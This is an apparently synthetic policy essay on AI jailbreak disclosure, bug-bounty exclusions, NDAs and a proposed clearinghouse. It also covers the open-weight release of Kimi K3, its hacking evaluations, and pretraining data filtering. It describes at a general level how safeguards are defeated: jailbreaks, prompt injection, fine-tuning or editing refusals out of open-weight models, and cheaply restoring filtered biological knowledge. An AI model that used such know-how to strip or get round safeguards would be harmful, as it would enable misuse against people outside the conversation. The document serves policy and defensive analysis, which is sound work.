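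### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

These exclusions are common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, each company's website and the wider web for a way to report flaws, and found none for 96 companies (36%). 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a reporting policy without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address or similar channel.

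Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided what these companies had written into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the problems they named.

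| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The 27% figure for jailbreaks comes from only 11 companies, so a policy change at one of them would move it by nine percentage points. The study also lacked access to the rules of private bounties, and a company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept reports of them. The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme.

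The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking helps to explain the exclusions. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model may then leak its user's data. The victim is a customer, as with an ordinary software flaw. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victim may have no connection to the company. Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", which is true of the software but leaves out what the user may do with the answer.

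Google still objects to disclosure programmes mainly because fixes take long-term work, and it has added that complete mitigation may not be feasible. This is a reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak as if each had its own fix, since a company could pay for hundreds of variants of one weakness, but it is a weaker argument against accepting reports, because developers need examples to make even a partial fix.

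OpenAI has argued, much as Google has, that problems with models are poorly suited to bug bounties because the company can't fix them directly. It does pay for universal biological jailbreaks, but it limits that programme to one dangerous subject and a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't have to judge thousands of complaints about rude or mistaken answers.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because people harmed by a model could use the records to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that this is why any particular report went unanswered, and outsiders would have difficulty telling this motive from an overworked safety team.

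Researchers also have legal worries, because testing for harmful answers can breach a developer's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But if a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for them.

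### What the non-disclosure agreements forbid

Members of Anthropic's biological bounty may say that the programme exists and they take part. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or other participants' names. Anthropic may use, share or publish the submitted material indefinitely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

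A jailbreak published before a fix could give attackers dangerous information immediately, so some period of secrecy is justified. Even after a fix, the full prompt may work on another company's model or give attackers a starting point for a variant. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because measuring general resistance requires questions that outsiders haven't prepared for.

The last of these reasons is also a reason to tell the other companies, but the agreements may prevent this. Taken literally, Anthropic's ban on disclosure outside the programme forbids telling OpenAI or a government agency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether researchers may tell other developers. Anthropic's policy for ordinary software flaws is much clearer. In it, the company promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. In an earlier version,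 now retired, it asked researchers to send a separate report to each affected company (Anthropic, 2026).

Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and attackers independently find such techniques at the invented rate used earlier, 0.1 a month. The finder tells only one company, which fixes its model within a month. If the other three hear nothing for a year, their models are still vulnerable at the end of it, and the chance that attackers have found the jailbreak by then is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. If all four companies hear on the first day and the slowest takes three months to fix its model, the chance that attackers find the jailbreak before every model is fixed is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

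The company that receives the first report could warn the others, and Anthropic's terms allow Anthropic to share what participants submit. But the person who found the jailbreak can't make the company do so, and a company has little commercial reason to help a rival quickly. Outsiders also can't learn how many jailbreaks have been reported to a developer, or how long the fixes took, unless the developer tells them.

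Strict NDAs may also deter the testers that bounty programs are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment is uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report similar complaints from Hacker News users about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. These complaints don't show how many capable testers stay away, because people who are content with an agreement have little reason to comment. But many jailbreakers already publish on X instead.

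Some people who find a jailbreak may prefer to sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that they might turn to a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. At Anthropic's top rate, a universal jailbreak that took 334 hours to find, the lower estimate given earlier for Fable 5, would earn about $105 an hour. Most people who search will find nothing, so the expected pay is lower.

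A narrower NDA could keep most of the benefits of secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems better than a broader NDA for most findings, although even a general description can reveal too much.

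### The clearinghouse proposal

Even with better NDAs, a finder would still have to contact each company and argue about severity with each one. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to do this work. It would handle a report in five steps:

1. A user or outside researcher submits a jailbreak of a released model, at any time of year. The clearinghouse checks the person's identity and sets limited confidentiality terms.
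2. The clearinghouse grades the jailbreak with a standard rubric that all the leading developers have helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It tells all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time.
4. An embargo gives the developers a reasonable period to fix their models. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse helps them share remedies, for example by securely hosting examples for training classifiers.
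5. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a bounty funded by the developers. It also publishes figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

Independent grading would address the conflict of interest in letting developers rate their own failures. The identity check would make it harder for criminals to use the system to learn about other people's findings, but it might put off people who work under pseudonyms, such as Pliny the Liberator.

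The embargo would put less pressure on AI developers than it does on software vendors. A vendor that misses CERT/CC's deadline knows that its customers and their attackers will soon learn about the flaw. Under the narrower NDAs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, the complete prompt would stay secret even after the deadline, so a slow developer would mainly risk embarrassment. Keeping the prompt secret is the right choice for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, since publishing a working prompt would endanger people who had no part in the delay.

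The figures on repair times would therefore put significant pressure on developers, but only if someone else checks the fixes. A clearinghouse could avoid disputes like the one over Anthropic's "resolved" jailbreak by rerunning the prompts before closing a case and trying variations to see whether the developer had blocked more than the original wording.

A store of working jailbreaks for every major model would also be an obvious target for thieves. The theft of the NSA's hacking tools shows that even a capable organisation can lose a similar collection. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting full prompts once every affected developer had a tested fix, but this would make it harder to check later models against old attacks.

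A new clearinghouse might also collect reports without acting on them. In June 2026 an executive order gave the US Treasury 30 days to form a separate clearinghouse for software flaws in critical infrastructure. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warned that it could function "like a committee" that collects information and then stalls, according to *Policy Pulse*. She argued that AI tools already find flaws faster than people can act on them. A jailbreak clearinghouse would have the same problem if it made reporting easier without giving developers more capacity to fix what was reported.

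### Existing pieces of such a system

British officials had considered this burden a year earlier in *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 AISI blog post written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It examined how far the disclosure methods used for software could be adapted to AI safeguards. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that the two agencies considered both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. They drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

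The agencies broadly welcomed such programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought the programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible reporting. But they warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. A developer should first have sound security processes, or it may mishandle reports.

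They advised defining what counts as a successful bypass, fixing the weaknesses that internal reviews find before inviting outsiders, and making each report easy to track and reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic define success in their biological bounties by giving participants set questions. Google's thumbs-down button does little to make a jailbreak reproducible, because it records the bad answer but not how the user got it.

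The agencies left open how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, how public a programme should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is being used. The clearinghouse proposal answers the first question fairly well but the other two only partly, because it sets no length for the embargo and its common rubric doesn't exist yet.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind warn one another about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often members exchange jailbreaks. Anyone who finds a jailbreak independently still has to persuade a member to pass on the report, and companies outside the Forum may not hear about it.

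In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that gives outsiders a more direct way to report AI flaws. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing coordination process, so the researchers didn't have to build a new institution or earn vendors' trust from scratch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the tool is still at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. A company that hears about a jailbreak from CERT/CC can still decide that jailbreaks are outside its policy.

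### Reports about open-weight models

When a jailbreak affects an open-weight model, a clearinghouse can tell the developer, but the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may still use the report to improve the next release. Kimi K3 resisted Barton-Cooper's prompt much better than Kimi K2.5 had, although the test results don't show that a report caused the improvement.

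The clearinghouse could also warn companies that host the model for others, which can put a classifier in front of it. Businesses that run their own copies could also add a classifier, or switch to another model. These companies are the most likely to act on a warning, because they don't want customers to misuse their products.

Reaching everyone else is harder. People who alter a model to remove its safeguards have no use for a warning about a jailbreak, although *Policy Pulse* argued in May that capable open-weight models bring "uncontrolled fine-tunes" within the scope of disclosure.

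An embargo can end for a closed model when the developer has installed and tested a fix, but for an open-weight model it might end once the main hosting companies have had time to add protection. The published repair times would also have to distinguish hosted services from downloaded copies, since a single "fix" date would make the problem look solved while many copies remained vulnerable.

A clearinghouse with limited staff should probably give low priority to a jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model, because attackers who have the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning anyway. It should act much faster on a jailbreak found on an open-weight model that also works on closed ones. The finder may have tested only the open-weight model, so the clearinghouse would need to try the technique on other companies' models before deciding whom to notify.

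## Kimi K3: a strong model whose weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Claude Fable 5 came back online. For the first eleven days, Moonshot ran K3 on its own servers and could have changed or withdrawn it like any closed model. It permanently lost that option when it published the weights on 27 July.

With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but reported that it consistently beat the other models in the company's tests. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run short of computing capacity.

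Publishing the weights let other companies meet some of that demand. Seven companies were soon selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about 24 times the size of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model.

### How well K3 could hack

Four days before the weights were released, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment*. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The other used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table includes the exact ExploitBench scores that The Decoder reported.

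| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for it, but much worse than the closed models. The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, K3 could sustain a long attack across several systems. On a harder set, it made progress but had no verified solutions.

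The averages may understate what a patient attacker could do. If K3's true success rate on the network attack is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But with only ten attempts tested, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts on a real company would be riskier.

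The closed models' lead over K3 is smaller for a criminal than the scores indicate. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' outside safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. A criminal without a working jailbreak might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more skilful model that blocks the request.

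### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

AISI and CAISI tested K3 as Moonshot had trained it, but anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the worst altered version might be. According to the model card, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as a capable attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even though OpenAI used its own training systems, the altered model did not reach the ability level the company classes as "High" risk.

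OpenAI also compared the altered model with open-weight models that people could already download. These unaltered models did nearly as well on most of the biological tests, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

This was a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because it assumed that the refusals would fail. But the result applies to the training methods of 2025, and the downloaded copies will still exist when attackers have better methods. The comparison with existing models can also justify a long series of releases that each look harmless. If every new open model is allowed to be 5% more capable than the last, ten releases make open models about 63% more capable.

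Nobody appears to have published a test of K3 like the one OpenAI ran. K3 would have been less likely to pass that test's comparison with earlier open models, at least on hacking, because it scored nearly a third higher on ExploitBench than the best of them.

### Copies without refusals

People can cheaply train or edit the refusals out of an open-weight model. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the testing organisation FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to jailbreak with prompts than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

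In K3's case, this took less than a week. By 2 August, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had a page for a copy that its uploader described as having no refusals. The page doesn't show how well the copy works, and removing refusals sometimes damages a model's other abilities. The change may not matter much for hacking, because the original already complied with hacking requests. It would matter more for requests that K3 does refuse. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, for instance, got harmful answers from the original at most a fifth of the time.

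Models altered to remove their safeguards are now common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies that other people had made so the models would run on ordinary computers. The rest were mostly blends of several models.

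In late 2025, someone released a tool that automated the work of altering models. People had been publishing about 89 original altered models a month, and over the next four and a half months they averaged about 338. The tool also brought in less skilled users. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anybody with a $400 laptop could now do what had been a job for a senior specialist (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026).

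*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Far fewer people were involved, because one person may download many models or the same one repeatedly. The average is also a poor guide to a typical altered model, since the tenth most popular alone had about 2.6 million downloads. This count is older than 10a Labs's count of 3,471 but much higher, probably because it didn't separate originals from repackaged copies.

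Most of these models are much weaker than K3. In 10a Labs's data, 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion parameters, and K3 is at least 350 times larger than those. Just holding K3's weights in memory would take 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, whereas the larger gpt-oss model fits on one. The $400 laptop could not run K3, so an amateur who wanted an unrestricted version would have to rent it from someone with a lot of hardware.

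Companies have started to offer that kind of service. In August 2026 a start-up announced an altered version of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released the same month, for customers who wanted help with offensive hacking and security testing. The Taiwanese article *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026) adds that the product still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Attackers don't need their own hardware to use a hosted product like this, but it also gives the authorities a company to regulate.

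It is hard to say how much harm altered models do. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended them, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful purposes. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre said police might use an altered model to simulate an attack.

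### Measuring how far open models lag

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag in time. They take the best open model's score and look for the date when closed models first reached it. If *O*(*t*) is the best open score at date *t* and *C*(*t*) is the best closed score, the lag *L* is the number of months for which

*O*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − *L*)

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The comparison used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because K3's weights weren't out yet. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,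 which was almost seven months older.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that the gap is larger on long attacks because open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise (*Import AI 465*, 2026). AISI was more cautious, treating the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

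Later measurements differ even more. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), calculated a lag of only about three months from the testing company Artificial Analysis's general benchmark scores. Raschka compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

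CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall and probably six.

| Who measured it | Open models | Ability | Lag |
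|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | probably 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading open models | Hacking | 6–7 months |
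| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | about 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because of timing. Epoch AI published its estimate eight days before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so it could not have included that model. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to attack systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), so Raschka's three-month estimate probably doesn't apply to hacking.

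Sudden jumps by closed models also distort the lag. When the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, they made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever recorded. An open model that in June matched the best closed model from February was four months behind. If open models had improved only slightly by December and still hadn't reached the level closed models reached in April, the lag would have grown to eight or nine months. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

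Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Mowshowitz thinks K3 does better on tests than in practical work, partly because Moonshot ran every test at the model's maximum effort. Mowshowitz also thinks Moonshot trained K3 partly by distillation, or teaching a model to imitate another model's answers. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible, since a closed model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to imitate.

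The hacking figures are more relevant to misuse than Raschka's general one, and have stayed between four and seven months since the summer. Counting closed models that only selected partners can use, such as Mythos 5, would probably lengthen the lag. Leaving them out makes sense for a business choosing a product, but not for a government estimating when a dangerous ability will become available to everyone.

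### The lag as time to prepare

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, companies with access to it can search their own software and fix what they find. They have until an open model reaches the same level, when attackers can use that ability without facing a developer's classifiers or monitoring.

Suppose a company needs one month to get access to the closed model, two to search its software and two to install the repairs. These durations are invented, but they show why a few months matter. With a lag of seven months, the company finishes two months before attackers get an equivalent open model, but with a lag of four months, it finishes a month after they do.

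The window is most useful to organisations that can get the best closed models. A small hospital probably can't, so it has to rely on its software suppliers having access. Defenders also lose some of that time when classifiers block security work, as Katie Moussouris complained about Fable 5. Attackers don't always wait for the open model, and the hackers in the Talos study were already getting past the safeguards of closed ones.

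The lag also limits how long a jailbreak is worth keeping secret. In the earlier calculation, secrecy delayed attackers by an average of ten months when nobody fixed the model. But if an unrestricted open model can do the same work after six months, the last four months of secrecy protect hardly anyone. Secrecy still helps somewhat if the closed model is easier or cheaper to use, but that advantage seems to be disappearing. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

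### The case for open weights

These low prices are also one of the best arguments for open weights. Several companies can rent out the same model and compete on price, and an organisation with its own hardware pays only for the computing. Fortune reported that K3 arrived as businesses around the world were questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Local control matters to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't replace the model with a version that behaves differently. K3 is too large for many hospitals to run, but they can run smaller open models.

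Independent researchers also need access to weights. Outsiders can question a closed model, but they usually need the developer's permission to examine its internal workings or test what fine-tuning does to it. AISI says some of its own safety research depends on access to weights. The Waterloo study found removable safeguards in all 21 models, which was possible because their weights were open.

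Customers can also suddenly lose access to a model, as Fable 5's did in June, but neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off a company that has its own copy of K3. The company still needs advanced processors, and the US restricts their sale to some countries, but a government can't easily switch off machines that are already running abroad.

Some supporters go further and defend models without refusals. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". Access to Mythos 5 is already unequal in this way. But an organisation with thousands of processors can do far more with K3 than a person with a laptop, so publishing the weights doesn't make their users equal.

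AISI accepts most of these benefits, but warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk. Many of the benefits don't require the most capable model to be open as soon as it is ready, because a hospital or safety researcher can usually do good work with a six-month-old model. A developer could therefore release a strong model as a hosted service, let outsiders test an altered version, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. Moonshot's eleven days were enough for a preliminary test but not for much repair work.

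### What anyone can restrict after release

Model-sharing sites can delete altered copies, and Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. In November, the uploader still had other altered models on the site, including one based on Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left similar ones online.

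The policy is difficult to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed the model's restrictions. A general-purpose model can be as useful to an attacker as one with "offensive" in its name, but a site that banned every altered model would also ban the ones researchers use.

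Deleting a model also leaves its copies available. People had repackaged each original in 10a Labs's data an average of 2.4 times, often on different accounts, and many versions were also on other sites. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which suggests that a site could disrupt distribution by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but up to 89% of the compressed copies remain, and anyone who downloaded the missing ones still has them.

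Commercial hosting is easier to control, especially for a model as large as K3. Willison reports that K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months. The requirement also covers altered versions of K3. This requirement seems designed to protect Moonshot's income, but Moonshot could also use the agreements to demand classifiers and account checks. Moonshot would have no such influence over hosts that fall below the threshold or ignore the licence.

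US law provided little help when K3 came out. 商傳媒 reported in September that the government's voluntary scheme for checking models before release doesn't cover open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards. Congress could impose legal duties on American companies that host altered models, such as the start-up selling GLM-5.3. Customers could then switch to a foreign host, but would lose some convenience and perhaps some legal protection.

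Export controls, which the US used against Fable 5, don't apply to K3 because a Chinese company published it, so there was no American export to license. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the first US rule to control model weights directly, exempted models with published weights. Before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Controls on advanced processors can slow the training of future Chinese models but can't recall weights that have already been published.

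The US has separate powers to keep foreign technology out of its market. In 2024 it used them to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. A similar order might stop American companies from hosting K3 or building it into their products, but it would do little to stop someone who already has the file from running it in private.

Governments can also act through purchasing. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive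 infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

A purchasing ban could reduce the danger of important American services depending on a model trained by a Chinese company, because federal contractors have contracts to lose and the government can inspect their systems. But it would not reduce misuse of K3, because it would not apply to criminals. More capable American open models might even increase misuse, since people can remove their refusals just as easily.

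## Removing dangerous knowledge before the weights are released

Fine-tuning can remove refusals with little compute because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model makes jailbreaking it less useful. Suppose someone jailbreaks an ordinary model and a filtered one, then asks both for help with a dangerous laboratory method. The ordinary model draws on research it learned in pretraining. The filtered model complies just as readily but has to guess, so its answer will probably be vague or wrong. Until someone puts the knowledge back, the jailbreak's capability gain on the filtered model is close to zero, and publishing a jailbreak for that model would do little harm.

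### A language model trained without biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained several language models from scratch to test this. They had an AI model list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then used a program to search all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A classifier could check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

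The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, which didn't show the model the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology didn't noticeably fall.

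The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents to try to teach them the missing material. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Harmless fine-tuning can also accidentally destroy a safeguard. The team fine-tuned its models on ordinary encyclopedia text, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same fine-tuning.

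Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were not consistently harder to make toxic afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Developers that filter their data therefore still need refusal training.

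### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of such an attack at about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report only that the models resisted up to that point, so full recovery might cost somewhat more.

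The data could cost more. The documents and accompanying test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help, and truly dangerous material might be harder to get. But as with removing refusals, only one group has to do this work if it shares the altered model.

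Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied a case where the data is mostly freely available. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering as a justification for publishing them. Most developers don't filter the data or add any other protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of the notable biological models that weren't general language models.

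The team trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, on protein data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. One test correlated each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

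Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's correlation on viruses by 0.124 and barely changed its results on other proteins. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained 36% as much skill on viral mutations as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on other mutations.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The table shows how much computation it took to restore the models' ability to predict hidden parts of viral proteins. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the costs assume $4 an hour for a high-end processor.

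| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest sizes tested, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. However, this is a long extrapolation, and large language models may behave differently.

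The loss also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for most of it. In the largest model, filtering hardly affected mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza. A filter that looks effective on average can therefore do very little about a particular virus of concern.

More encouragingly for defenders, the models mostly needed data from a virus family to perform well on that family, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might work better than filtering alone. Models could still regain some ability without those sequences. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in viral mutation prediction between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

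These results come from one type of model, with a single training run for each size and filter. They reflect skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm. The team trained its models for less time than the original versions were trained, and longer training would probably have made filtering more effective. The team withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because the findings might help someone misuse these models.

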